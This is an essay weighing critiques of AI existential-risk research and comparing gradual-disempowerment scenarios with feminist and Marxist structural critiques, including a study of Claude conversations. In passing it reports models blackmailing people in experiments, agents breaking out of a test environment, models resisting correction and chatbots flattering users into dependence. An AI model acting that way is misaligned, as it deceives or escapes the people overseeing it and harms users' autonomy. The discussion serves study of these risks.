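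Uptake of criticism is less reliable. When someone shared Ahmed and colleagues' paper on LessWrong, a forum central to the community, one reader replied that the introduction was hard to read and never stated its main point. That may be fair, but it doesn't address the claim that the community's way of life shapes its conclusions.

The study by Ahmed and colleagues shows where an unexamined assumption could spread in AI safety, but it can't show that safety researchers are more insular than their critics. Ahmed and colleagues did not set out to compare AI safety with other fields, and they say they leave aside parallel communities such as AI ethics. Researchers in both fields tend to collaborate with their own side, and most academic disciplines also recruit students, train them and then review their papers.

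### *Democratising Risk*

Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, try to identify such assumptions. Both worked in the field, Cremer at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Kemp at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and they call the study of global catastrophe vital. They criticise what they call the techno-utopian approach, which combines transhumanism, strong longtermism and total utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise total well-being, including that of people who don't exist yet.

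Cremer and Kemp argue that few people hold this combination of views. In one survey, fewer than a quarter of philosophers described themselves as consequentialists, and only some of those would be total utilitarians. In a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association, 90% of the 760 members who responded were male. Cremer and Kemp concede that these figures don't show whether the views are right, but they think it is risky for a small group to rely on one unusual moral outlook in decisions that would affect everyone.

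Cremer and Kemp's best example shows how a moral assumption can turn into a policy recommendation. Nick Bostrom originally defined existential risk to include a permanent failure to reach "technological maturity". By that definition, a world in which people lived sustainably and equitably for a billion years without much new technology would be an existential catastrophe, just as extinction would. Anyone who accepts this will see a lasting ban on advanced AI as a disaster in itself, and will prefer to make the technology safe. Cremer and Kemp point out that in *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord ranks AI as the largest source of existential risk but recommends research on aligned AI rather than delaying or stopping its development.

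They suspect that many writers in the field also see technological progress as more or less unstoppable, and they cite weather modification as a counterexample. The United States tried to lengthen the monsoon during the Vietnam War to disrupt enemy supplies, and an international convention that opened for signature a few years later seems to have curtailed further research.

This criticism fits the field less well than it did in 2021, since many people who worry about AI catastrophe now campaign for a pause or a ban. But it was a good criticism because it showed how an assumption affected a conclusion, so readers who rejected the assumption could reconsider the conclusion. As a remedy, Cremer and Kemp suggest studying the probability of extinction separately from the ethics of extinction and from the question of which futures are best. People who disagree about whether digital minds would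 matter could then still work together to estimate the danger from an engineered virus.

Harding would also ask who paid for the research. Cremer and Kemp report that by December 2021, Open Philanthropy, a foundation set up by a Facebook co-founder and his wife, had granted $196 million for work on potential risks from AI. Some donors also held advisory positions at the institutes they funded. In *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, Cremer writes that she and Kemp lost "sleep, time, friends, collaborators, and mentors" in disputes over, among other things, whether the paper should be published and whether it would cost their institutions money. If critics reasonably fear for their funding, authority in the field isn't very equal, even if no donor ever punishes anyone. But the field didn't suppress the paper, which Cremer and Kemp republished in a 2024 collection on global risk.

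### A narrow group can still be right

In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences asked nine scientists to assess whether carbon dioxide would warm the planet. All nine were men, and nearly all worked in the United States. They estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would raise temperatures by 1.5 to 4.5 degrees. More than four decades later, after thousands of researchers from around the world had worked on the question, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gave a likely range of 2.5 to 4 degrees.

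A more varied panel might have given people in 1979 more reason to trust that answer, but it wouldn't have changed how fast the planet warmed. Applying Longino's norms is similar to auditing a company. A company that fails an audit may still have accurate accounts, and an auditor can't learn how much money it has just by finding that nobody checked the receipts.

A flaw in how people form a belief about risk doesn't show whether they overestimate or underestimate it. Members of a community who read the same alarming books might exaggerate the danger. But many AI safety researchers work at AI companies, own shares in them, or have friends there, which could give them reasons to think the danger is manageable. In Cremer and Kemp's own example, people who strongly want advanced technology might accept more risk to get it, which would also push against alarm. A critic who wants to lower the estimate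 has to show that the pressures towards alarm are stronger.

### How much the experts disagree

Published estimates of the danger vary widely. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) reports that Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI in the coming century at one in ten. AI researchers surveyed in 2016 gave a median probability of 5% to an outcome as bad as extinction. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023 and again got a median of about 5%. Depending on the question's wording, 38% to 51% of respondents gave such an outcome at least a 10% chance.

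Forecasts depend heavily on how the question is worded. Grace and colleagues asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the combined answers gave an even chance by 2047. When they asked about every occupation instead, the date was 2116, even though an occupation is more or less a set of tasks.

Forecasting tournaments are supposed to do better, because participants have to explain their reasoning and respond to one another. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together experts and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting political and economic events. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. Longino would like much about this process, which had a venue, plenty of criticism and a shared standard of accuracy, but months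 of argument hardly narrowed the gap.

Three years later, the institute could check some of the short-term forecasts. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts had given 8.6%. AI systems did so in July 2025. Still, participants who had done better on the short-term questions were not noticeably more or less worried about extinction, so we can't use this track record to decide whom to believe about 2100.

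All of these figures predate the mathematical results and the Hugging Face attack of 2026. A newer exercise, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used the Delphi method, in which experts usually answer anonymously over several rounds and see how others have answered. Anonymity helps limit the influence of authority, because nobody knows which answer came from a famous professor. But the 272 experts' rankings of what concerned them most can't be converted into a probability of extinction.

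Readers should also be careful not to count one survey as several pieces of evidence when different papers repeat its numbers. Cremer and Kemp note that Ord's estimate for AI relied on a survey of machine learning researchers, and several later papers cite a survey by Grace and colleagues for their own predictions.

### How likely is likely enough?

A person who acts on incomplete evidence can be wrong in two ways, by taking a precaution against something that wouldn't have happened or by failing to take one against something that does. The argument from inductive risk holds that how much evidence we should demand depends on how bad each mistake would be. Richard Rudner, who gave the best-known early version in 1953, wrote that we should want stronger evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. The argument isn't specifically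 feminist, but feminist philosophers of science have found it useful because it gives values a definite role in science without allowing people to believe whatever they like.

Suppose that a catastrophe would cost 1,000 units of whatever we care about, and that a precaution costing 5 units would prevent it entirely. If the probability of the catastrophe is *p*, then the precaution saves 1,000 × *p* on average. It is worth taking when that is more than 5, which means when *p* is above 0.5%. The threshold changes if people value things differently, or if the precaution works less well:

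| Loss from the catastrophe | Cost of the precaution | Share of the risk it removes | Acting pays above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5 | all | 0.5% |
| 2,000 | 5 | all | 0.25% |
| 1,000 | 50 | all | 5% |
| 1,000 | 5 | half | 1% |

At a threshold of 0.5%, the median AI expert in the 2022 tournament should take the precaution and the median superforecaster shouldn't. If both thought extinction was twice as bad, both would take it, even with their probability estimates unchanged. If they thought the precaution did ten times as much harm, perhaps by delaying new medicines, neither would take it. So agreeing about the probability is neither necessary nor sufficient for agreeing on what to do.

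However, the values only set the threshold. Wanting an international treaty on AI, or disliking the people who issue the warnings, is no reason to think the danger is greater or smaller than the evidence suggests. *Big bang, low bar* is also about the threshold, since it argues that graver dangers deserve attention at lower probabilities.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner that scientists could avoid the problem by reporting probabilities and leaving decisions to others. That is good advice, but it doesn't remove values completely. Heather Douglas, who revived Rudner's argument in 2000, discussed pathologists who examined the same slides of rat livers on three occasions and counted different numbers of tumours, because some slides were borderline. Whether they erred towards "tumour" or "no tumour" affected how dangerous the chemical being tested seemed. Forecasters of AI catastrophe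 have to make similar choices, such as whether to count a world where people survive but have lost most of their influence as a catastrophe. They should state their choices and preferably give the probability under each alternative.

The calculation also breaks down if the loss can grow without limit. Cremer and Kemp cite Bostrom's suggestion that even a 1% chance of 10⁵⁴ future people makes tiny reductions in existential risk more valuable than saving a billion lives. By that reasoning, a precaution that killed a billion people would be worthwhile if the probability of catastrophe was above about 1 in 10⁴³. No one can estimate a probability that small, and almost any far-fetched scenario could justify such a precaution. Philosophers call this problem fanaticism. Cremer and Kemp propose that the field ignore risks that fail some basic test of plausibility. But a 3% or even 0.38% chance of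 extinction is far too high to raise this problem, so the objection doesn't defeat the case for caution about AI.

Very low estimates can be too low because they ignore the chance that the argument behind them is wrong. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) point out that the probability an expert calculates assumes that the expert's argument is sound. Suppose a sceptic is 95% sure of an argument that the chance of an AI catastrophe is only 0.01%, and thinks the chance would be 10% if the argument is wrong. The overall chance is then 0.95 × 0.01% plus 0.05 × 10%, or about 0.51%, which is just enough to justify the precaution in the first row of the table. Nearly all of this 0.51% comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. The same reasoning reduces very high estimates, since the argument for doom could be wrong too.

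### The case against putting numbers on it

Some critics think that no one should be giving these probabilities. *Calamity Theory* (Schuster and Woods, 2021), a critique from the humanities, objects that "rational" has come to mean quantification in existential-risk studies, with methods that include the probability theory of the insurance industry. An insurer can price a house fire because thousands of houses burn every year. There is no record of past extinctions by AI, so a figure of 3% summarises people's judgement rather than a count of events. However, in an essay for CAPAS, a research centre at Heidelberg University, Schuster says that Bostrom was right to insist on the urgent study of existential risks, but that the field's terms are too limited and its self-criticism too weak.

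Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) make a similar complaint about probabilities after reviewing the academic literature on AI and existential risk. In September 2024 they searched two large databases and found 233 items. Removing duplicates and papers that were only loosely relevant left 81, and at least two of the three researchers read each paper. They wanted to know how the papers defined AI, how they handled time and probability, and what they assumed about the economic and political conditions in which AI develops.

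They found that many papers compared AI with humans as though the two were competitors, and that many defined dangerous AI by consciousness, sentience or something similar, usually without showing how a machine could acquire it. Hardly any discussed the chips, data centres, investment and politics on which AI depends. One exception was by David Thorstad, who argued that limited resources and the laws of physics would eventually slow the growth of AI. Another compared out-of-control AI to a capitalist economy whose only goal is to earn a return.

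The review's criticism of the definitions is sound. The argument that misalignment is a risk doesn't require consciousness, so a paper weakens its case by making the danger depend on machines "waking up". The lack of economics is also a gap, because how soon dangerous systems might arrive depends on who pays for them.

Bareis and colleagues are less convincing about numbers. They say that probabilities create an "aura" of objectivity and turn authors into experts who seem able to calculate the future. This can happen, and the figures they quote vary widely. By their account, one pair of philosophers suggests that a certain kind of AI agent could reduce the risk of catastrophe to about 0.05%, while another philosopher argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100 at the latest. But readers can easily see that these philosophers disagree because their claims are specific. Bareis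 and colleagues conclude that the scenarios are speculative "wishful worries" rather than plausible futures that policymakers should prioritise. This is also a judgement about probability, but it doesn't include a number, so a reader can't tell whether they mean one in fifty or one in a million. In the example above, acting would be worthwhile at one in fifty but not at one in a million.

The conclusion also goes beyond what their method can support. They examined how papers present the danger, and a badly written paper can still be about a real danger. They searched in 2024, so they missed the experiments in which models blackmailed people. They also searched only indexed journals and books, which excluded the preprints and forum posts where much of the field's work appears. They acknowledge that their databases don't contain all scientific views.

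### When nobody has lived through the event

Standpoint theory works best when somebody has already experienced the harm, as Joy Buolamwini had with facial recognition software. Nobody has experienced the permanent disempowerment of humanity, and human extinction would leave no survivors to learn from.

In *The Existential Roots of Existential Risk*, a chapter of *Calamity Theory*, Schuster and Woods argue that reducing existential risk only makes sense through concrete situations of suffering such as colonialism, racism and economic oppression. They draw on existentialist philosophers, who start from the life of a mortal person with a body rather than from humanity in the abstract. They also point out that care and mutual dependence, along with technology, have helped people survive recent catastrophes such as the COVID-19 pandemic.

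Their claim is too strong if it means that we can learn about new dangers only from familiar kinds of suffering. Physicists worked out that a chain reaction was possible before anyone had suffered from one. But people who have lived through smaller disasters know things that a theorist might miss. When the mayor of New Orleans ordered everyone to leave before Hurricane Katrina in 2005, residents without cars were well placed to see what was wrong with the plan, though they had no special knowledge of where the storm would go.

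Cremer and Kemp describe a way of assessing risk, used by climate scientists and disaster researchers, that helps to separate these two kinds of knowledge. It divides a risk into the hazard, people's exposure to it, their vulnerability, and their response, since a response can also do harm. With AI, the hazard might be a model that resists correction. Researchers need experiments to find out whether a model will do this, and a data labeller in Nairobi has no obvious advantage in answering that question. But the labeller may know which checks the company skips when a deadline is close. A nurse may know that nobody on the night shift could run the ward if the software had to be switched off, and a welfare claimant may know that the official who is supposed to review the computer's decisions approves them all.

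People who carry out human oversight can correct a risk estimate that takes that oversight for granted. If a safety plan relies on someone pressing the off switch, it helps to ask the person whose job that is. Their knowledge can raise or lower the estimated risk, so standpoint theory doesn't favour either side in advance. This knowledge matters more for less severe losses of control, where an organisation might still recover, than for a sudden takeover that no one could have stopped.

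### Applying the norms to the critics

Critics of existential-risk research have assumptions, audiences and careers too. Bareis and colleagues suggest asking whether people who write about the danger have a personal, financial or political interest in drawing attention to it. Strong objectivity would require asking the same question about scholars who have built their reputations on exposing hype.

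A reader from the other side could have caught two mistakes in their own paper. It says that the close ties between the investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen and Vice President JD Vance helped to move the existential-risk agenda to the centre of American policymaking. But Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) lists "existential risk" among the names of a campaign against technology, which is close to the opposite of promoting it. The paper therefore confuses two groups that have been fighting each other over regulation for years. It also makes a trivial mistake in calling AlphaGo, the program that mastered Go, "Aleph Alpha", which is the name of a German AI company.

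Grba's *Insidious Imaginaries* (2025) has a bigger problem with uptake. Grba objects to Bostrom that there is no reason to think software with a predefined goal would conceive of domination and make it its ultimate purpose. But in Bostrom's argument from instrumental convergence, power is a means to other goals, so it doesn't have to be the ultimate purpose. Thorstad's objections to that argument are much stronger. Grba also calls psychological maturity "chronically iffy" in the computer science and technology communities, which is unlikely to encourage people in those communities to keep reading.

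Critics also face unequal authority. Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, quotes Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, the editors of a special issue of the journal First Monday on AI and power. They argue that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what people can say in mainstream computer science publications. If so, critics need other venues, and the special issue gave them one. But publishing separately also makes it easier for critics to avoid the people best able to spot their mistakes.

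The most embarrassing case for feminist scholars is a hoax paper that Peter Boghossian, James Lindsay and Helen Pluckrose sent to the journal *Feminist Theory* in 2018 under the invented name "Stephanie Moore". They later published it as *Super-Frankenstein and the Masculine Imaginary*. It claims that AI safety research expresses a "masculine imaginary", that wanting to control a superintelligence is itself a form of domination, and that a good superintelligence would have to be fundamentally irrational. The hoaxers wanted to show that journals would publish dense, incoherent theory as long as it attacked science, whiteness and men.

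The journal hadn't accepted the paper, which was still under review when the hoax ended. It had invited a revised version and written that two reviewers thought the paper "a strong piece". The only comment that the hoaxers reproduce asks for a shorter text in the journal's style.

This reflects poorly on the journal, because the paper makes claims about how a superintelligence would behave, and neither reviewer seems to have asked for evidence or suggested showing it to someone who works on AI safety. In Longino's terms, the journal was a venue with little criticism. The reviewers may have been reassured by the paper's true claims, such as that AI systems learn prejudices from their training text, which the hoaxers took from a real study in *Science*.

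One hoax shows that journals can accept nonsense, but not how often they do, or whether it happens more in feminist theory than elsewhere. The hoaxers got seven of their 20 papers accepted by various journals, but they didn't send comparable nonsense to journals in other fields. In 2005 three computer science students at MIT wrote SCIgen, a program that generates meaningless papers. A computer science conference accepted one, but few people concluded that computer science was a fraud.

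A fair test would need a comparison group. Someone could write pairs of papers with the same errors, one concluding that fear of superintelligence is a masculine fantasy and the other that superintelligence will probably kill everyone. They could then send both to feminist journals, computer science conferences and AI safety forums. If each community caught the errors only in the paper it disagreed with, the problem would be partisanship. If feminist journals missed the errors in both papers and the others didn't, the hoaxers would have a much better case.

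## Do structural critiques and gradual disempowerment describe the same danger?

Feminist and Marxist scholars have long explained how institutions can harm most of the people who depend on them without anyone planning it. AI safety researchers who worry about gradual disempowerment describe a catastrophe that would happen in much the same way. It would not require an AI system to break out of a test environment, as OpenAI's agents did.

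Structural critiques and accounts of gradual disempowerment describe largely the same process. They differ on whether institutions served most people in the first place, whether capitalism or AI is to blame, and whether people could win their influence back. Some of their remedies overlap, but they differ on who should own the machines.

### How people could lose influence without a takeover

*Position* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), the conference version of the paper *Gradual Disempowerment*, argues that institutions serve people reasonably well for two reasons. People control them directly, by voting and by choosing what to buy. Institutions also can't run without people, since companies need workers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas need someone to repeat them. Kulveit gives more weight to the second reason in *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, where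 he argues that to the extent that civilisation serves human interests, it does so mostly because people are useful to it.

AI could replace workers one job at a time, as each employer copies its competitors, and institutions would then have less reason to look after people. For example, a property developer choosing between flats and a data centre will build the data centre if AI companies can outbid households for the land and electricity.

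Something similar could happen to culture. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes on the paper, praises its point that cultures have had to keep people productive, and therefore alive. A religion that told its followers to stop eating would not last, because its followers would die. If AI systems could produce and spread ideas by themselves, an idea might spread even if it was terrible for people.

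These changes would reinforce each other. Companies that earn more can spend more on advertising and lobbying, which affect what people believe and which laws pass, and those laws may help the companies earn still more. People could try to reverse the process by voting, spending their money differently or refusing to work, but all three would have become less effective. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss of influence could become permanent, so they count it as an existential risk.

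### A state that stops depending on wages

Suppose a country collects 100 billion crowns a year, 80 billion from taxes on wages and 20 billion from taxes on companies. Trade unions demand a one-off payment to families that would cost 6 billion. Half the workforce goes on strike for three months, so the state loses an eighth of its wage taxes, or 10 billion, which is 4 billion more than the payment would have cost.

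Twenty years later the state still collects 100 billion, but only 20 billion comes from taxes on wages and 80 billion comes from taxes on companies that run on AI. The same strike now costs the state 2.5 billion, so the government can save money by waiting for it to end. If a company that pays a tenth of the company taxes threatens to move abroad, the state could lose 8 billion, so the finance minister will probably agree to talk to the company.

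The change also affects decisions that nobody strikes over. If the state spends 100,000 crowns on a child's schooling and later collects 160,000 in extra tax on the child's wages, even a government concerned only with revenue has a reason to pay for schools. If the extra tax falls to 40,000, that reason disappears. Ministers may still pay, but only because they care about children or because parents vote.

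However, elections can protect people who have little economic leverage. Pensioners pay little tax on wages and can't go on strike, yet many democracies treat them generously because they vote. Evidence from oil states, which also get much of their revenue without taxing wages, is mixed. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil wealth was associated with less democracy. Ten years later, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over a longer period and found no such effect. Norway has a great deal of oil and has stayed democratic. But even an oil state needs people to staff its offices and army, so these cases don't show what happens when a state hardly needs anyone.

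People might also keep their influence by owning shares in AI companies and having AI advisers invest for them. This would help shareholders, but most people own few shares or none. It would also make everyone more dependent on the state. Someone who lives entirely on dividends could lose everything if the government stopped protecting shareholders, whereas a worker who loses her savings can earn more.

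*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that the paths to gradual disempowerment rely on misaligned AI, and treats them as less worrying than AI systems that seek power. If everyone had an AI adviser that really served their interests, it would presumably warn them that they were losing influence. That would help, but a bank that heeded the warning and kept its loan officers could still lose customers to a cheaper bank. Many systems would serve institutions rather than individuals, and a tax office's AI could do exactly what the tax office wanted while citizens lost influence.

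### Decisive and accumulative risk

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes slow catastrophes from sudden ones more generally in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). Kasirzadeh calls the familiar takeover scenario "decisive" because a single abrupt event causes the catastrophe. "Accumulative" risk comes from smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society until another event makes it collapse for good.

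Her example is set in 2040, when automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth, and people have trouble telling real news from fabrications. An AI-driven cyberattack then shuts down power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash already unstable markets, false stories turn people against each other and hinder repairs, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

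Kasirzadeh describes a catastrophe that starts with many ordinary systems, each affecting particular parts of society, and becomes dangerous as their effects combine. A decisive catastrophe instead starts with one superintelligent system that can reach almost everything and that nothing slows down. The effects Kasirzadeh has in mind are manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, economic upheaval and violations of rights, which critics of the industry already study. She notes that Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google to warn about AI, has said his concerns differ from Timnit Gebru's, which he does not think are "existentially serious". Kasirzadeh replies that we can't separate the two kinds of risk neatly if social harms can add up to an existential one.

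Kasirzadeh's account is more convincing about catastrophe than about existential catastrophe. One objection is that people have recovered from the collapse of past civilisations. She answers that the modern world is much more connected, and points out how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. Greater connection explains how a collapse could spread, but not why nobody could rebuild, and most economies did recover from the pandemic. She allows for a weaker reading of her view, in which the accumulated harms would be catastrophic but not existential.

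Her scenario also differs from the one Kulveit and colleagues describe because in hers, society breaks down. In the country that no longer depends on wages, the electricity might never go out and the trains might run better than ever. Someone watching for market crashes and failing hospitals could miss people's loss of influence.

### Harm without a villain or a rogue machine

Structural critics of technology have many examples of this kind of harm. The sociologist Judy Wajcman, who helped establish feminist technology studies, argues that technology and gender relations shape each other. The historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan showed, for example, that washing machines made each load easier, but women still spent about as long on housework as before. People came to expect cleaner clothes, and housewives took over work that servants and commercial laundries had done. No one had planned this outcome,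 and it happened even though the machines worked.

Marxist feminists look for the economic reasons behind such results. Silvia Federici, who campaigned for wages for housework in the 1970s, argued that employers depend on women's unpaid cooking, cleaning and childcare, because without that work there would be no workers to hire. The philosopher Nancy Fraser argues that capitalism relies on care, nature and public institutions without fully paying for them, and tends to use them up. An employer who cut working hours so that parents could look after their children might lose business to one who didn't, so each firm has a reason to make parents work longer hours, even though all firms will need the next generation of workers.

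Gradual disempowerment has the same features. Competition pushes people into choices that few of them would make together. They come to depend on arrangements they can't easily leave, and the people who are worst affected have little say. *Extinction-level capitalism*, a personal essay by Butterick, a lawyer and programmer, combines the two accounts. It argues that AI could gradually corrode liberal democracy by amplifying the concentration of capital, without any malfunction or malicious person. The socialist press has also noticed the overlap, and Jacobin's *AI-Driven Worker Displacement Is a Serious Threat* (2025) lists *Gradual Disempowerment* among the predictions that came before a wave of public anxiety about jobs.

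### Being needed has never been enough

The most serious disagreement is about the starting point. Kulveit and colleagues begin from the claim that societies are already "fairly aligned" with what people want. *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, a 2026 essay by a newcomer to AI safety, questions the basis for this claim. It cites Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, who studied 1,779 American policy questions from between 1981 and 2002 and concluded that when a majority of citizens disagreed with economic elites or organised interests, the majority generally lost.

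That study is weaker evidence than it sounds. Other political scientists reanalysed the data and found that rich and middle-income Americans wanted the same thing on about nine questions in ten, and that the rich got their way on only slightly more than half of the rest. Kulveit and colleagues say in a footnote that they don't mean existing institutions are just. Their argument requires only that institutions are partly aligned with people's interests and could become less so, which can be true even of institutions that serve people badly.

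Federici's work raises the harder problem that institutions can need people's labour without serving them. Housewives did work that the whole economy needed, yet for a long time they had little money or political power. Slaveholders needed enslaved people's labour even more directly.

They lacked the ability to refuse. On 24 October 1975, about 90% of the women in Iceland did no paid work, housework or childcare. Schools and shops closed, fathers took their children to the office, and the following year parliament passed a law on equality between the sexes. Iceland had depended just as much on women's work before the strike, but the strike showed that women could withhold it together.

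This suggests a correction to the theory of gradual disempowerment. People have influence when others need something from them and they can refuse to provide it. AI threatens the first condition, and laws against striking, debt, immigration rules and domestic violence can remove the second. A safety researcher who tracked only the number of remaining jobs might therefore think people still had influence after many had lost it.

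The correction also helps predict who would lose influence first. The International Labour Organization estimated in 2023 that the share of jobs generative AI could automate was more than twice as large for women as for men, largely because many women do clerical work. A migrant whose visa depends on her employer might lose her influence before she loses her job, because she can't risk going on strike. Humanity as a whole would lose its influence only at the end of a long process, decades after some people had lost theirs.

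### Is the cause capital or AI?

Many Marxists see AI as the latest in a long line of machines that capitalism has used to displace workers. In *Secular Immiseration*, Moraitis reads Marx as saying that capitalism continually pushes workers out of some jobs and draws them into others, leaving them permanently insecure. On this reading, people are wrong to blame AI for that insecurity, because capitalism causes it and AI is a tool that capitalism uses.

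But in that story employers always go on to hire someone. A weaver who lost her work to a power loom might find a job in the factory, or her daughter might find one in an office. If AI could do both the old jobs and the new ones, employers would stop hiring displaced workers, and workers would lose the bargaining power that came from being hard to replace.

Abolishing private capital would not remove the danger of gradual disempowerment. If a country had no private companies, and the state owned every AI system and got nearly everything it needed from them, its planners would depend on citizens as little as the finance minister does in the earlier example. In a capitalist country without such AI, employers might exploit people badly but would still need them.

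Capitalism has more influence on how quickly people hand over their work, and to whom. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) argue that developing advanced AI in an economy organised around growth is likely to increase social, environmental and existential risks. That seems right, although rival states can put similar pressure on each other even without private companies. For example, an army that waits for a human to approve each decision may fear losing to one that doesn't.

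### Could people win their influence back?

Structural critics mostly assume that people can change the systems that harm them, and they can point to the abolition of slavery and to votes for women. Gradual disempowerment is an existential risk only if people lose this ability. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines permanent disempowerment as the loss of both meaningful influence over civilisation's future and any realistic way of restoring it. Handing decisions to AI doesn't meet this definition by itself, since people might still be able to take them back.

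Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, tries to explain how they might lose that ability. AI systems that compete for attention make a visible crisis seem more urgent than a slow, serious problem. Governments then move money and experts from prevention to emergencies until nobody is left who could plan for the long term or challenge the AI's recommendations. Meanwhile, the systems keep applying the values people gave them decades earlier.

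The second step is the most plausible, because organisations lose skills they don't use. If a benefits office lets software decide every claim for 20 years, the officials who could have spotted a bad decision will have retired without training anyone. Sahoo's dates are much less reliable, because they come from equations Sahoo chose rather than from observations of any government. In the simulation, human capacity falls past the point of no return within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 years with standard safeguards such as a right to contest decisions.

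The structural critics' own history gives the best reason to fear that disempowerment would be permanent. Workers and women who gained power often did so by refusing to work, fight or obey, and sometimes by persuading soldiers to refuse too. If institutions no longer needed any of these people, past victories would be a poor guide to what the next movement could achieve.

### Evidence from conversations with Claude

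Most of this is about the future, but in *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for something related in how people use AI now. Two of the four researchers had also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*. The other two were at Anthropic, which makes Claude, the chatbot they studied.

The researchers analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025, using a tool that protects privacy by summarising conversations. One version of Claude screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical requests. A more capable version rated the rest, from "none" to "severe", on their potential to give the user false beliefs, replace the user's moral judgement, or take over personal decisions. The researchers could seldom tell from a transcript what someone truly valued, so they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment rather than whether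 it happened.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, the potential to distort someone's picture of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1,140 in the sample. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such cases daily. Signs that people had adopted false beliefs and acted on them appeared in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that people had acted against their own values appeared in 0.018%. Both figures are probably too low, because someone who regrets taking a chatbot's advice may never tell it.

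About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of all use. Some users asked Claude dozens of times in one conversation what to write to a romantic partner. They appeared to send its answers word for word and to wait as many hours as it told them to. A few later regretted messages they had sent, saying things like "it wasn't me".

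The ratings are only moderately reliable. More than 95% were within one level of a human's rating, but the scale has just four levels, so a model could call a moderate case mild and still pass that test. The definition also leaves room for disagreement. Sharma and colleagues are concerned when Claude flatly labels someone's partner "toxic" or "abusive". Such a label could turn a user against a decent person, but it might also help a woman regain some control over her life if her partner has spent years telling her that his violence is normal.

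The finding most relevant to structural critics is that users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment positively more often than average. Such conversations also became more common among rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues aren't sure why, and the increase may reflect a change in who left ratings. A company that trained its chatbot to please users could make them more dependent without intending to, and a company that refused to train its chatbot this way might lose users to a competitor.

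None of this shows that people are losing influence over institutions. Someone who lets Claude write her love letters can still vote and go on strike. Sharma and colleagues suggest a possible connection: people who work with AI may outcompete people who don't, even if the resulting work reflects human values less well. Testing that would require studying workplaces and governments, because a sample of conversations can't show who made the final decision.

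### Would people let it happen?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, published in August 2026, the Czech philosopher Petr Jedlička critiques the scenarios from Kulveit and Kasirzadeh. He credits them with bringing society into a debate that had mostly been about machines. But he thinks both remain technologically deterministic, meaning that technology drives most of the change and people mostly put up with the results. The scenarios include only feedback loops that make matters worse, and leave out those that might slow things down, such as strikes, new laws and public anger.

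Jedlička cites the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, and the Hollywood writers who demanded protection from AI in 2023. He expects AI to divide societies between people whose jobs depend on it and people who have lost theirs. Countries would also respond differently, because the European Union, China and the United States have different institutions. If enough people believe that superhuman AI is coming, they might cause an upheaval that stops it from arriving, which Jedlička calls a "social singularity".

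This is close to Wajcman's view that society and technology shape each other, and a good reason to doubt that people would lose their influence quietly. Even the British monarchy, sometimes cited as an example of gradual loss of power, didn't lose its power peacefully. Parliament fought a civil war and beheaded one king, and another fled the country 40 years later.

Kulveit and colleagues partly answer this objection. As Jedlička acknowledges, they consider revolt and expect security forces equipped with AI to contain it. His own examples also show how much successful resistance depends on the resisters being needed. Hollywood writers went on strike for nearly five months and won limits on AI because the studios couldn't make their programmes without them. The Luddites lost after thousands of soldiers were sent against them.

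Both sides could therefore be right about different periods. Resistance has a good chance while companies and governments still need people, and a much worse one afterwards. Jedlička accepts that a failed uprising could strengthen the existing order and that events might follow the gradual scenarios for years before unrest broke out. His critique gives a reason to think a smooth decline is less likely, but it doesn't show that resistance would succeed.

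### What the two sides would do about it

A universal basic income would satisfy neither structural critics nor people worried about gradual disempowerment. It would pay people's bills, but a government that no longer needed them could cut it, and they could no longer threaten to strike. A Marxist feminist would add that it leaves the machines with the same owners and doesn't settle who looks after the children. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, political constraints and corporate resistance to taxes prevent a basic income from working properly.

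Several other proposals overlap more. Sahoo recommends that people make certain important decisions slowly and without deferring to AI, so that they don't lose the ability, and would give long-term planning a budget that can't be diverted to emergencies. Fraser could support this for much the same reason she defends time for care, which is that competition tends to use up both. O'Neill and colleagues want developers to favour AI tools that increase people's autonomy over agents that act for them. They would also cap resource use and replace the pursuit of maximum output with "satisficing", or settling for enough. An AI safety researcher could accept most of these measures without accepting the case against economic growth.

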